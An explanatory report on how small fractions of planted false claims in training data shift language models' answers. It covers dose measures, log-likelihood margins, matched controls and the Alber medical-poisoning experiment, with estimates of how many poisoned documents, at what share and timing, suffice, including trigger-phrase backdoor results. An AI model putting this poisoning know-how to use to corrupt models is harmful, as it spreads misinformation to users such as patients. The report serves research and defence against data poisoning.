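# How small fractions of false claims in training data shift what language models believe

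## What counts as a dose and what counts as a belief

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Its developers train it on enormous collections of text, much of it from the public web, and it learns facts along with grammar and style. Some of that text is false, so researchers have begun to plant known falsehoods in training data to find out how many it takes before a model gives the false answer, whether later training undoes the damage, and how anyone could tell.

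Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, replaced 0.001% of a training corpus with medical misinformation and found that the resulting models were more likely to propagate medical errors. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, planted errors about general knowledge and saw few false answers at a false share of 10%, then a sharp rise at 50%. Much of the 50,000-fold gap between 0.001% and 50% arises because the two percentages are fractions of different things. The two groups also tested for different outcomes.

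### From repeated sentences to stored facts

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position in the training text, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The training software then adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the token that came next slightly more probable. This reduces a penalty equal to the negative natural logarithm of that token's probability. If the model gives "Tokyo" a probability of 0.01 after "The capital of Japan is", the penalty is 4.6; at a probability of 0.5, it is 0.7.

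Training applies the same adjustment whether a sentence is true or false, so a sentence that names Kyoto as Japan's capital raises the predicted probability of "Kyoto". If nine sentences in ten name Tokyo and one names Kyoto, in otherwise identical wording, the model gets the lowest average penalty by giving "Tokyo" a probability of 0.9 and "Kyoto" 0.1.

Training on a single sentence changes a model's parameters very little. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) inserted new facts into the training data of OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and tracked each fact's log probability. It jumped right after the model trained on the fact, then fell until the model saw the fact again. The model acquired knowledge through many of these small gains, each partly lost before the next. The jump was largest for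 the exact wording, smaller for paraphrases, and smallest for questions that required combining facts.

The probability a model gives to a fact can rise slowly and unevenly during training, even when nobody disputes the fact. *LensLapse* (Okada, Sakai and Watanabe, 2026) used saved snapshots of Pythia-70M, a very small model, to track how it completed "The capital of Japan is the city of". The probability of "Tokyo" stayed near zero for roughly the first 1,000 training steps, and "Tokyo" became the top guess at step 8,000. It then lost that place for most of the next 48,000 steps, while the common word "the" became more likely. The final probability of "Tokyo" was 0.082.

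A model can learn more from its training data than a set of memorised sentences. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models on biographies of invented people, each with six attributes such as a birthplace and an employer, and tested them on sentence patterns that training had never used for that person. The models first learned general statistics, such as which birthplaces are common. They then reached a plateau with almost no knowledge of individuals, which lasted longer when there were more people, and learned facts about particular people only after it. During the plateau, the models were developing a recall mechanism in which early layers combine the parts of a name into one representation, middle layers use it to look up stored associations, and a late layer selects the attribute that the sentence calls for. The number of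 times a fact appears does not fully determine whether a model retains it. The models in *LMEnt* (2025) forgot some facts that occurred more than a thousand times and learned some that occurred ten times or fewer.

Developers train a model in stages, and a falsehood can enter at any of them. **Pretraining** comes first, is by far the largest stage, and gives the model most of its knowledge. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes the next stage, **mid-training**, for one model family as continued next-token prediction on more carefully chosen text. **Post-training** then turns the model into an assistant. For another family, the open Olmo 3 models, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) lists 5.93 trillion tokens of pretraining, 150 billion of mid-training and 45 billion of post-training. Post-training therefore used less than 1% as many tokens as pretraining.

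**Continual pretraining** is further next-token training of an already trained model on new text. Developers use it to add a subject, a language or more recent material without starting from scratch, as *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) explains. They often mix in some of the old text because the new material can otherwise overwrite what the model learned before, according to *Beyond Static Models* (2026). Many experiments on false claims also use continual pretraining because it takes far less compute than a full training run. This affects how to interpret their results, because the model has already learned the true fact when it sees the false claim. When false claims are scattered through the original pretraining data, the model sees them alongside the truth from the start.

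### Three ways to state a dose

*Token share* is the fraction of a model's training tokens that are in false text. *Topic share* is the fraction of training statements about a given claim or topic that are false. *Exposure count* is the number of times a claim appears in training, whatever the size of the corpus.

In a hypothetical corpus of 100 billion tokens, 10 million concern one topic, such as a particular vaccine. Someone replaces 1 million of those 10 million with falsehoods, in documents of 500 tokens each. The token share is 1 million over 100 billion, or 0.001%. The topic share is 1 million over 10 million, or 10% (assuming that false and true statements are about equally long). The number of false documents is 1 million over 500, or 2,000. The token share equals the topic share times the topic's fraction of the corpus, here 0.01%. Published results often omit that fraction, and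 without it readers can't convert one share to the other.

| Invented corpus | Token share | Topic share | False documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million false tokens in a topic of 10 million | 0.001% | 10% | 2,000 |
| 5 million false tokens in a topic of 10 million | 0.005% | 50% | 10,000 |
| 1 million false tokens in a topic of 2 million | 0.001% | 50% | 2,000 |
| 1 million false tokens in a topic of 10 million, corpus of 1 trillion | 0.0001% | 10% | 2,000 |

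False claims that make up a tiny share of all training tokens can still be a large dose on a subject that few people write about. If a topic has only 2 million tokens, the same experiment can be reported as a 0.001% dose, measured against all training tokens, or a 50% dose, measured against the topic's tokens.

The number of documents can differ from the number of exposures to a false claim. If 2,000 documents each state the same false claim once, one pass through the corpus gives 2,000 exposures to it. If the documents are instead split evenly among 20 false claims, each claim gets 100 exposures per pass, or 300 over three passes.

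Real experiments differ just as widely. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) planted 250 documents averaging 1,680 tokens, or 420,000 in total. That was 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which trained on far more text. The documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, not to accept a false fact, so the experiment is useful here only for showing how the percentage depends on the total amount of training text.

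Churina and colleagues built their continual-pretraining corpus entirely from statements about the facts under test, so their 50% is a topic share, the fraction of text on those facts that was false. By their stated settings, the whole run covered at most about 12 million tokens, of which at most about 6 million were false. Six million tokens would be about 0.0001% of a pretraining corpus the size of Olmo 3's. The comparison is rough, since the model saw these tokens all at once and after the rest of its training, but it shows that the 50% figure alone gives little idea of how much false text was involved.

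Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, report enough to work out all three measures. In one set of runs, they trained a model on 1,000 false statements and 465 true ones about the capital of each of 11 countries. The topic share is 1,000 out of 1,465, or 68%. The false statements made up about 35% of the training tokens, and the model went through them three times, so it saw each false claim 3,000 times. By all three measures, this dose is far larger than a web corpus is likely to contain for a false claim about the capital of France.

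### The log-likelihood margin

Churina and colleagues define a model's beliefs as "learned preferences between competing factual alternatives". They measure the preference by giving the model a prompt and comparing the probabilities of two continuations, one true and one false:

margin = log p(true answer | prompt) − log p(false answer | prompt)

Suppose that after "The capital of France is" a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.08 and "Marseille" 0.02. The margin is the natural logarithm of their ratio, log(0.08/0.02) = log 4, or about 1.39. After training on false statements, the probabilities are 0.03 and 0.06, and the margin falls to log 0.5, or about −0.69. A negative margin means that the model gives the false answer a higher probability than the true one, which makes the claim an *adopted falsehood* by this test. Both probabilities can be small because the margin compares only these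 two answers. About nine-tenths of the probability goes to other continuations, such as "a" or "located", and doesn't affect the margin.

The margin is also related to topic share. A model that exactly copied the frequencies in its training text would have a margin of log 9, about 2.2, at a topic share of 10%, and a margin of zero at 50%. Real models can differ from these values because they may have already learned the fact in earlier training, and because true and false sentences seldom share their wording.

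The size of the margin between the true and false answers matters as well as its sign. When Tian and Rizoiu halved the dose to 500 false statements, their smallest model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. A test that records only right or wrong would have shown no change in those 15 cases, but the model's average margin in them had dropped from 18.4 to 0.15 per token.

When answers run to several tokens, the scoring method can change which answer a model appears to believe. Churina and colleagues add up the tokens' log probabilities, which penalizes longer answers, while Tian and Rizoiu average them per token in their direct questions. If a true answer has two tokens, each with probability 0.5, and a false answer has one token with probability 0.3, adding favors the false answer by 0.18, while averaging favors the true answer by 0.51.

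The margin also differs from the answer a user sees. It compares two fixed candidates, while the model writes its answer token by token and may include either candidate, both, or neither. Churina and colleagues therefore score written answers separately, as correct, poisoned or ambiguous. In a smaller study with 12 countries, Tian and Rizoiu found that Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, stated a false capital 17 times, and in 10 of those cases the true capital had the higher score. So in these runs, a positive margin did not guarantee a correct written answer. None of the three models they checked stated the true capital when the false one had the higher score.

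Written answers can also give inconsistent results. When asked for just the city, the same Llama model gave the false capital for 1 of 12 countries under a strict scoring rule and for 6 under a looser one. When asked for a full sentence, it gave the false capital for 11. These are all *direct probes*, tests that ask for the altered fact itself, yet their results differ, so a count of adopted falsehoods means little without a description of the test.

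### The matched control

If a model gives worse answers after training on false statements, either the falsehoods or the additional training itself could be responsible. Zucchet and colleagues found that training models on a new set of invented people quickly corrupted what the models had stored about the old set, even though nothing in the new text contradicted the old.

A *matched control* separates the two causes. The researcher trains a second copy of the model in the same way and on the same amount of text, with true statements wherever the first copy saw false ones, and then compares the two copies. Tian and Rizoiu did this with Qwen3.5-9B-Base, an open model from Alibaba, and scored the results on MMLU, a benchmark of 14,042 multiple-choice questions. The original model got 77.35% right. The copy trained on text that gave Beijing as the capital of Spain got 72.97%, and the copy trained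 on the correct capital got 73.28%. Both copies scored more than four points below the original, but they differed from each other by only 0.31 points, which is small enough to be due to chance.

After training on true statements only, Llama answered all 12 factual questions correctly. But when Tian and Rizoiu asked it to make simple A-or-B choices, it repeated one passage of its training text on all 768 prompts. The copy trained on false statements failed on 648 of the same prompts, which would have looked like an effect of the falsehoods without the true-only control.

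Relying on a single control can also be misleading. Tian and Rizoiu repeated the capital experiment with two more random seeds, which change the chance elements of training. In one of those pairs, the copy trained on false claims came out 10.4 points ahead of the truthful copy, because the truthful run had gone unusually badly. For some experiments they therefore trained a second truthful copy to see how much two truthful models differ.

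### Why call it belief?

Many people object to using the word "belief" for language models. In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), Shanahan argued that a bare language model does not really know anything, because "all it does, at a fundamental level, is sequence prediction". On this view, only creatures that can look at the world and correct themselves have beliefs. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan allowed that loose talk of beliefs is natural and said he aimed to urge caution, not to take a metaphysical position.

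Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply to the objection that what a system is built to do doesn't determine how it does it. A system built only to predict text might predict better by keeping track of what is true. They leave open whether any model does this, and they think the word "belief" would probably not be very useful if none does.

Experiments on false training data don't need a demanding definition of belief. In *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, Hase and colleagues (2021) count a model as having a belief if attributing one helps to predict what it will do. They call this sense of the word "maximally bland (but maximally useful!)", a phrase borrowed from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested this idea in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They asked models for 16 different outputs about each case,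 including probabilities, yes-or-no decisions and bets, and checked whether a single number inferred from some of the answers could predict the others. It predicted them well for highly capable models and much less well for weaker ones.

This report uses "belief" in that behavioural sense, which implies nothing about understanding or experience. The result for weaker models calls for caution, because much of the work on planted falsehoods uses small models, whose preference on one prompt may poorly predict their preference on the next. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter standard called belief depth, which also covers whether a model reasons with a claim and keeps it when challenged.

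## The medical experiment with 0.001% of training tokens

The best-known result on small amounts of false training text comes from medicine, and it rests on a looser test than the log-likelihood margin or belief depth. Alber and colleagues trained models from scratch on a corpus that contained false medical articles, had the models write short passages on medical topics, and counted the passages that could harm a patient. At the smallest amount tested, 1 million false tokens among 100 billion, the share of harmful passages rose by 4.8 percentage points. The corrupted models did as well on medical exam questions as uncorrupted ones.

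### The corpus and its exposed parts

The corpus was The Pile, a public dataset for training language models that the research group EleutherAI released in 2020. It combines text from 22 sources, which Alber and colleagues sorted by how easily a stranger could have put false text into them at the time of collection. They classed 15 as "stable" because someone vets the material, such as peer reviewers and the US National Library of Medicine for the two PubMed collections, or governments for patents and parliamentary records. The seven they classed as "vulnerable" are Common Crawl and OpenWebText (both copies of web pages), GitHub, Stack Exchange, Hacker News, and user-submitted subtitles for films and for YouTube videos.

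Some of these placements are debatable. Wikipedia counts as stable because volunteers moderate it, though according to the paper's supplement, vandalism of a little-read article might last long enough to enter a copy of the site. PubMed is vetted, but it still contains older papers that recommend treatments doctors have since abandoned, as the technology news site TechSpot points out in its account of the experiment.

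Most mentions of medical concepts in The Pile come from the PubMed collections, but Common Crawl also supplies a significant number. False medical text on the open web could therefore plausibly reach a model, though these counts don't show how much would. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) object that earlier studies ignored the filtering that developers apply to web text before training. Alber and colleagues put their false articles directly into the training data, so 0.001% is the share that the model processed. If someone posted the same articles online, only a fraction might get through the filtering.

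### Attacked and unattacked concepts

For the first experiments, Alber and colleagues picked 20 concepts each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. These 60 concepts appear more than 14 million times in The Pile, in about 4.5% of its documents. Terms related to depression, stroke and blood pressure are among the most frequent, and names of specific drugs are among the rarest.

Some of the concepts in each domain were targets, and the others served as controls. The supplement reports 50,000 machine-written false articles per domain and 5,000 per attacked concept, which implies ten attacked concepts and ten controls per domain. The controls show whether the harm stays with the subjects of the false articles or spreads to the rest of medicine.

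For these experiments, the group trained seven models of 1.3 billion parameters, one clean and six corrupted, which matches three domains at two doses. Each model processed 31.4 billion tokens in 30,000 steps of about a million tokens. In the corrupted runs, the training software drew 0.5% or 1% of the tokens from the false articles. The supplement gives an average of 5,242 or 10,484 false tokens in each batch of 1,048,576. TechSpot incorrectly describes these doses as shares of the relevant information on a topic rather than of all training tokens.

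| Model | Token share of false text | False tokens in the whole run | False tokens per training step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion parameters, one domain | 1% | 314 million | about 10,500 |
| 1.3 billion parameters, one domain | 0.5% | 157 million | about 5,200 |
| 4 billion parameters | 0.1% | 105 million | about 1,050 |
| 4 billion parameters, vaccines | 0.001% | 1 million | about 10 |

The first two doses, 0.5% and 1%, are very large. At an average of 600 tokens each, 50,000 articles total 30 million tokens, so a model at the 0.5% dose trained on its false articles about five times, and a model at 1% about ten times. Even at 0.5%, the model trained on some 26,000 articles about each attacked concept, counting repeats, so an effect was to be expected.

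The researchers then limited the attack to vaccines and lowered the share of false text in stages to see how little would still work. They tested the smallest share, 0.001%, on a 4-billion-parameter model trained on 104.7 billion tokens. The false text consisted of 2,000 articles totaling 1 million tokens, or about 500 tokens each, and one article appeared every 50 training steps.

In all these runs, the false articles replaced randomly chosen ordinary text. Almost all of the Pile's accurate text on the same subjects remained, so the models learned from both the false and the accurate text.

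### Harmful passages

In the first experiments, each model completed five openings, which consisted of a concept's name followed by "is", "symptoms", "risks", "treatment" or "diagnosis". The software replaced the name with random synonyms and required at least 30 new tokens. It also chose among likely tokens with some randomness, so the same opening could lead to different passages. Clinicians then judged whether each of hundreds of passages was harmful in a blinded review.

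Reviewers could count a passage as harmful even if it repeated nothing from the false articles, and nobody compared the model's probabilities for a true and a false answer. The review therefore measures how dangerous a model's medical writing is, but it doesn't show that the model adopted any particular falsehood.

At 0.5% and 1%, the corrupted models wrote more harmful text about the attacked concepts than the clean model did. According to TechSpot, they also wrote more of it about medical subjects that the false articles had not targeted. This could mean that the models had learned to write unsafe medical text in general. A simpler explanation is that an article about one medical concept usually mentions several others. A false article on a neurosurgical operation may well name drugs, symptoms and complications, so even untargeted concepts could have appeared in false text many times. Counting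 those mentions would help distinguish the two explanations.

In a sentence that Tangermann quotes in *Poison the AI Well*, the paper reports "a 4.8 percent increase in harmful content" for the lowest vaccine dose. If the baseline were 20% of passages, this could mean a rise to 24.8% or to just under 21%. The reported P value, 0.038, rules out the second reading. (A P value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the false text had no effect.) For a rise from 20% to 21% to reach that value, the clinicians would have had to read more than 10,000 passages from each model, and they read hundreds. So the increase must be in percentage points, which would mean 24 more harmful passages if they read 500 from each model.

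TechSpot reports that at the 0.001% dose "over 7 percent of the answers" contained incorrect information. That is a rate, while the paper's 4.8% is a difference between two rates, and TechSpot doesn't say which model it describes or how often the clean model was wrong. The figure may be an increase from another run that someone mistook for a rate. Either way, it shouldn't be used in place of the paper's figure. Tangermann writes that at this dose "the entire thing falls apart", which is hard to reconcile with the model's unchanged exam scores.

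### How firm is the lowest-dose result?

A P value of 0.038 is just under the usual threshold of 0.05, and it may overstate the strength of the evidence. When Alber and colleagues later tested remedies on the same model, they used one-tailed tests, which can detect a change in only one direction. If the 0.038 also comes from a one-tailed test, the two-tailed value would be about 0.077, and a 95% interval for the increase would run from roughly −0.5 to 10 points. If it is already two-tailed, the interval is roughly 0.3 to 9.3 points. Either way, the data are consistent with effects ranging from close to zero to about twice the reported size.

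The test also treats passages as the sample, so it can't account for differences between clean models trained with different random seeds. Tian and Rizoiu found that such differences can be large, at least in continual pretraining. Comparing several clean models would give a much better idea of how unusual a 4.8-point gap is.

The clean model is also an imperfect control, because it was trained on ordinary text from The Pile where the corrupted model was trained on false articles about vaccines. A matched control would have been trained on 2,000 *accurate* articles about vaccines. Without one, part of the increase could come from the extra vaccine text itself, for instance if a model trained on more text about side effects writes about them more often and makes more mistakes as a result. This seems unlikely to explain the whole effect at the higher doses, but for an increase of 4.8 points,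 even a small contribution matters.

The choice of openings also matters. Five of the ten used in the vaccine experiments suggest harm: "risks for", "side effects of", "dangers", "may cause" and "risks". Both models completed the same openings, so the comparison is fair, but the size of the gap may differ for questions that patients ask. In *Diagnosing our datasets*, Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025) asked four general-purpose models about 12 disputed or debunked medical claims. The models endorsed the claim in 10% of answers when asked whether any evidence supported it, and in 31% when the question assumed it was true ("How does X cause Y?").

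The result is still plausible, because larger doses also raised the amount of harmful text, and it would be odd if the effect vanished abruptly somewhere above 0.001%. The supplement describes 0.001% as the smallest dose found to increase harm significantly. A smaller dose, such as 0.0001%, might do nothing, or its effect might be too weak to detect in a few hundred passages. Carew, who summarised the paper for the medical digest JournalFeed, lists as a further limitation that all the models learned from a single dataset.

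### The lowest dose as a topic share

The published counts of medical terms allow only a rough estimate of how much of the text on vaccines was false at the lowest dose, 0.001% of training tokens. The 60 concepts in the first experiments appear in 4.5% of documents, an average of 0.075% per concept if no document mentions more than one. If vaccines are mentioned about as often as the average concept and documents are about equally long, about 1.3% of the text on vaccines was false (0.001 divided by 0.075).

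This estimate could be off by a factor of ten. Many documents mention several concepts, so the average concept appears in more than 0.075% of them, which lowers the topic share. Vaccines may also be a more popular subject than the average concept on the list, which would lower it further. But most documents that mention vaccines say little about them, while the false articles were entirely about them, which raises the share.

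Jia and colleagues counted the false medical claims already in public corpora. They estimated that 46,000 documents in Dolma, a corpus of 2.3 trillion tokens, support the claim that vaccines cause autism, or 31% of the documents that took a side. That is 2,000 supporting documents per 100 billion tokens, the same density as the lowest dose in the vaccine experiment. RedPajama, another public corpus, has about 1,600 per 100 billion tokens, and the older C4 has about 470.

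The match is a coincidence, and the estimates are rough because Jia and colleagues had a language model classify at most 100 documents for each claim. The Pile, which includes many biomedical papers, may also contain fewer such documents than Dolma. Still, a model trained on web text has probably been exposed to thousands of false documents about vaccines before anyone plants one, and the clean model in the experiment was presumably trained on some as well. If so, the 4.8 points measure the effect of adding to falsehoods already in the training data.

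In a corpus with Dolma's proportions, every 100 billion tokens would include 2,000 documents supporting the autism claim and about 4,450 against it. If all 2,000 planted articles had supported that claim, the share of documents on the topic that support it would have risen from 31% to 47%. The real articles may not have all supported a single claim, so the actual shift for any one claim could have been much smaller. Jia and colleagues also found that the share of supporting documents tracked the models' false answers better than the number of supporting documents did, which suggests that the share is the more informative measure.

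### Exam scores

Alber and colleagues gave the clean and corrupted models seven sets of test questions, five of them medical.

| Benchmark | Questions | Task |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | Questions from medical board exams |
| MedMCQA | 4,183 | Questions from medical entrance exams |
| PubMedQA | 500 | Yes, no or maybe, based on a research abstract |
| MMLU, clinical knowledge | 272 | Multiple choice |
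| MMLU, professional medicine | 265 | Multiple choice |
| LAMBADA | 5,153 | Predict the last word of a story passage |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | Choose the most plausible continuation of a scene |

Small models often favour an answer because of its position in the list. To cancel this out, the researchers presented the choices in every possible order, averaged the probability the model gave each choice, and took the choice with the highest average as the model's answer. Under this method, the corrupted models scored as well as the clean ones.

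Some of these tests were unlikely to show a difference between the models. With 272 questions, two models' scores must differ by seven or eight percentage points before the gap can be distinguished from chance, assuming their answers are independent. MedMCQA is large enough to reveal a gap of about two points. Models this small may also have been close to guessing on board exams, in which case false training data could not have lowered their scores much. Exam questions also seldom test the altered facts, so even a capable model could pass while repeating falsehoods about vaccines elsewhere.

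NYU Langone, the senior author's hospital system, describes the unchanged benchmark scores as unexpected. This finding has the clearest practical consequence of any in the paper, because hospitals and developers commonly use these benchmarks to judge medical models.

### Three remedies that didn't help

Alber and colleagues tested three ways to repair a corrupted model. They tried two on the 0.001% model and the third on a model with 0.1% false text.

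The researchers tried three remedies, none of which significantly reduced harmful passages. First, they added a sentence to every prompt telling the model to keep to evidence-based medicine and avoid harmful responses. Second, they used a search program to find the closest match to each opening among 23.5 million PubMed abstracts and placed that abstract before the opening, so that the model had relevant and mostly reliable text to draw on. Third, they trained the 0.1% model further, with ten passes through 16,407 medical questions and answers.

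The first two results are weaker evidence than they appear. The models had not been through post-training, so they had not learned to follow instructions or use supplied documents, and the supplement warns that other models might respond differently. Also, completely undoing the effect of the false articles would have lowered the rate of harmful passages by only 4.8 points, a difference barely distinguishable from chance in the original comparison. The fine-tuning result is more informative because it comes from a model given a hundred times the dose of false articles, but the question-and-answer pairs covered medicine in general and may have contained few direct corrections.

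### Checking the output against a knowledge graph

The remaining defence left the model unchanged and checked its output. Alber and colleagues did this with a knowledge graph, a database that stores each fact as a triplet of two concepts and the relation between them, such as a drug that "may treat" a disease. They used a trimmed version of BIOS, which its developers compiled by algorithm from PubMed. The trimmed version had 21,706 concepts and 416,302 triplets.

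OpenAI's GPT-4 picks out the medical statements in a passage and rewrites each as a triplet. A smaller model then searches the graph for the concepts and relation closest in meaning, so that "lung cancer" can match "lung carcinoma". If the graph contains the matched triplet, the statement passes. Otherwise, the program treats it as potentially harmful. Negative statements need another step because the graph stores almost none. For example, "Aspirin does not treat hemorrhagic stroke" is closest to a triplet meaning that aspirin may treat it. That triplet isn't in the graph, so the program marks it false, then reverses that result because of the "not".

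The screen caught 91.9% of harmful passages, a measure known as recall. Its precision, the proportion of flagged passages that really were harmful, was 80.3%. (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, give 81.3%, but only 80.3% fits the published F1 score of 85.7%, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.)

These figures overstate how well the screen works, because most of the test passages were harmful. The supplement also reports that the screen classified 78.1% of passages correctly. If all four figures describe the same passages, about 71% of them were harmful, and the screen flagged about 56% of the harmless ones. A program that flagged every passage would have had an F1 of 83.4%, 2.3 points below the screen's. Harmful passages would be rarer in ordinary use, so most flags would be false alarms. If 20% of passages were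 harmful and the error rates stayed the same, 29% of the flags would be right.

The look-up itself reached an F1 of 99.3% when the group skipped GPT-4 and tested the program on triplets taken directly from the graph, with scrambled versions as falsehoods. That test removes the difficulty of interpreting free text and guarantees that every true statement is in the graph. Real passages contain true statements that no graph has recorded, such as recent findings, and the program can't distinguish these from falsehoods. It also can't show that a model's training data contained false text, because a harmful passage from a model trained on clean data looks the same.

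### From 4 billion parameters to larger models

The researchers trained their own models, which were small even at the time and had no post-training. NYU Langone incorrectly writes that they injected misinformation into "the most popular LLMs, such as GPT-4 and LlaMA 2". Llama 2, a Meta model with up to 70 billion parameters, appears in the paper only in an extrapolation. It was trained on 2 trillion tokens, so the same attack would take 40,000 articles, which is 0.001% of those tokens at 500 tokens per article.

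The calculation assumes that the effect depends on the token share, so a model trained on 20 times as much text would need 20 times as many false articles. But in Souly and colleagues' experiments with trigger phrases, 250 documents had a similar effect on models of every size. If false medical claims worked the same way, 2,000 articles would also be enough for Llama 2, at a token share of 0.00005%.

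False claims about vaccines may not behave like trigger phrases. A trigger phrase occurs nowhere else in the corpus, so no other text contradicts what the model learns about it, whereas a larger corpus contains more accurate text about vaccines. Slocum and colleagues found that models typically began to accept a planted fact after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. The smallest amount of vaccine misinformation tested is at the bottom of that range, but their documents all supported one claim and were introduced after pretraining, when the model was training on little else. The vaccine experiment can't show whether the effect depends on the share or the absolute amount of false text, because the runs with 1.3 and 4 billion parameters also differed in the length of training and in the learning rate, which sets how much each step changes the model.

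## How many repetitions it takes to learn a claim

The vaccine experiment left open whether the effect of false text depends on its share of the training data or on the number of false documents. This is easier to study with claims that no other text contradicts, such as the birthplace of an invented person. Models learn unrefuted false claims in much the same way, since training applies the same adjustment to true and false sentences.

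### Gain and loss after each exposure

The basic measurements come from *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024). Chang and colleagues had GPT-4 write 120 passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars, and inserted them into the training data of partly trained OLMo models. A third of the passages appeared once, a third ten times word for word, and a third ten times in different paraphrases. The repeats were 100 training steps apart, or about 420 million tokens.

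Each exposure's gain in log probability wore off quickly at first and more slowly later, with every tenfold increase in the time since the last exposure costing about the same fraction of it. For the 7-billion-parameter model and verbatim repeats, the published slope and end point give roughly

fraction of gain left = 0.25 × log₁₀(105 billion / tokens since the last exposure)

By this formula, the model keeps about 60% of the gain after 420 million tokens, 30% after 6.3 billion and nothing after 105 billion. The last figure is extrapolated, because the measurements stopped at 6.3 billion tokens.

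A claim therefore has to recur before the earlier gains wear off. Under the simplifying assumption that gains add up and each decays by this formula, the total gain from a claim repeated every 10 billion tokens settles at about 0.9 times the gain from a single exposure, measured just before the next exposure. For a claim repeated every billion tokens, it settles at about 11 times. Training for longer at the same frequency doesn't raise these levels, since exposures more than 105 billion tokens old no longer contribute. Chang and colleagues call the longest interval at which a model can still learn a claim the "learnability threshold". They suggest that it explains why models fail to learn rare facts however long they train.

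The interval probably depends more on training steps than on tokens. When the group cut the amount of text per step to a sixteenth, the estimated point of complete loss fell from 105 billion tokens to 2.8 billion, but only from about 25,000 steps to 11,000. An interval measured in tokens in one training run may therefore not apply to a run with a different batch size.

Larger models gain more from each exposure. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo gained more than the 1-billion-parameter one. Longer pretraining made no clear difference, as versions saved after roughly 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens gained about equally.

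Because models forget, it also matters when in training a claim appears. For *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on web text, into which they inserted biographies, book passages and test questions up to 256 times each. When all the insertions came in the first quarter of a 100-billion-token run, the finished 1-billion-parameter model had not memorised them. When they came in the last quarter, it remembered more than when they were spread over the whole run. This agrees with the OLMo estimates that a model of that size loses a verbatim gain within about 40 to 60 billion tokens, since 75 billion tokens followed the last insertion in the first-quarter run.

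In Chang and colleagues' experiments, the model gained more from verbatim repetition than from paraphrases, even on test sentences with new wording, but it also forgot more quickly. By the end of the measurements, the two groups of passages had reached a similar level. Forgetting was modestly slower with paraphrases in seven of nine comparisons. Paraphrases had a clearer advantage in one of the tests by Wei and colleagues, who gave their 8-billion-parameter models only a person's name and asked for the other details. At high repetition counts, the model trained on paraphrased biographies answered more accurately than the one trained on exact copies.

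### Plateaus and critical shares

The OLMo models were already well trained when the new passages appeared. Earlier in training, a model may learn almost nothing about individuals. Zucchet and colleagues observed such a plateau, and its length was nearly proportional to the number of people in the training data.

To find the cause of the plateau, the researchers recorded a trained model's attention patterns, which determine which earlier tokens the model draws on at each position, and imposed them on a new model from the start of its training. With patterns recorded after the plateau, the new model had no plateau. The plateau therefore came mostly from building the recall mechanism, and much less from storing the facts. It was also shorter when some people appeared far more often than others, probably because the model could build the mechanism on the frequent ones. The model then took longer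 to learn the people who appeared rarely.

Churina and colleagues saw a similar pattern in models that already knew the true facts. The models' preferences stayed stable for long stretches of training on false statements, then switched abruptly to the false answer. A test partway through training could show no effect even shortly before the switch.

More training ends the plateau, but it may not help if a claim is too rare for the size of the model. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reports on models trained on a mix of ordinary web text and biographies of invented people. A model of 70 million parameters, trained on biographies of 320,000 people, learned almost nothing about them when the biographies made up 25% or less of the training tokens, and its accuracy rose steadily only above 30%. A model of 410 million parameters,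 trained on biographies of 1.28 million people, had an accuracy near zero at 30% and about 80% at 40%.

Gu and colleagues then extended the smaller model's run at a 20% share to 512 billion tokens. Each biography now appeared about 3,000 times, and accuracy was still near zero. The 20% share covered 320,000 people, so each person accounted for only 0.00006% of the training tokens.

### Why limited capacity produces a threshold

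Gu and colleagues explain these results by the limited amount of information a model can store, about two bits per parameter in earlier experiments. Training lowers the average penalty over all the text, so an ideally trained model would use each bit of capacity to store whatever lowers that average most.

If a fact comes up in a fraction *f* of the training text, each bit of information the model stores about it lowers the penalty by one bit whenever the fact comes up, so the average penalty falls by *f* bits. This holds until the model has stored the whole fact, and the reduction is the same for all equally frequent facts.

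The return on general web text diminishes as the model stores more of it. If the average penalty on web text falls with capacity *M* as *A* × *M*^(−α), where *A* and α are constants, one more bit lowers it by about α*A* / *M*^(α+1). (This leaves out a small correction for the share of web text in the mixture.) In a small model, this return is higher than *f*, so all the capacity goes to general patterns of language and none to the facts. In a larger model, the most valuable patterns are already stored and the return on the next one is lower. Once it drops below *f*, additional capacity goes to the facts. Equally frequent facts all cross this point together, so the model goes from learning almost none of them to learning most of them within a narrow range of sizes. The threshold frequency is

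*f* = α*A* / *M*^(α+1)

A model can thus fail to learn facts it has room for, because using that room for something else lowers the average penalty more. Extra passes through the same mixture don't change how much each use lowers the penalty, which would explain why the model learned so little from 3,000 exposures.

The formula also predicts how the threshold changes with model size. Gu and colleagues estimated α at 0.283 from the penalty on web text, which predicts that the threshold is inversely proportional to model size to the power 1.283. In their training runs with biographies of varying frequency, the measured power was 1.152, so a model ten times larger can learn facts 14 times rarer. Within the released Llama 2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families, larger models also answered questions about less popular subjects, with popularity measured by Wikipedia page views.

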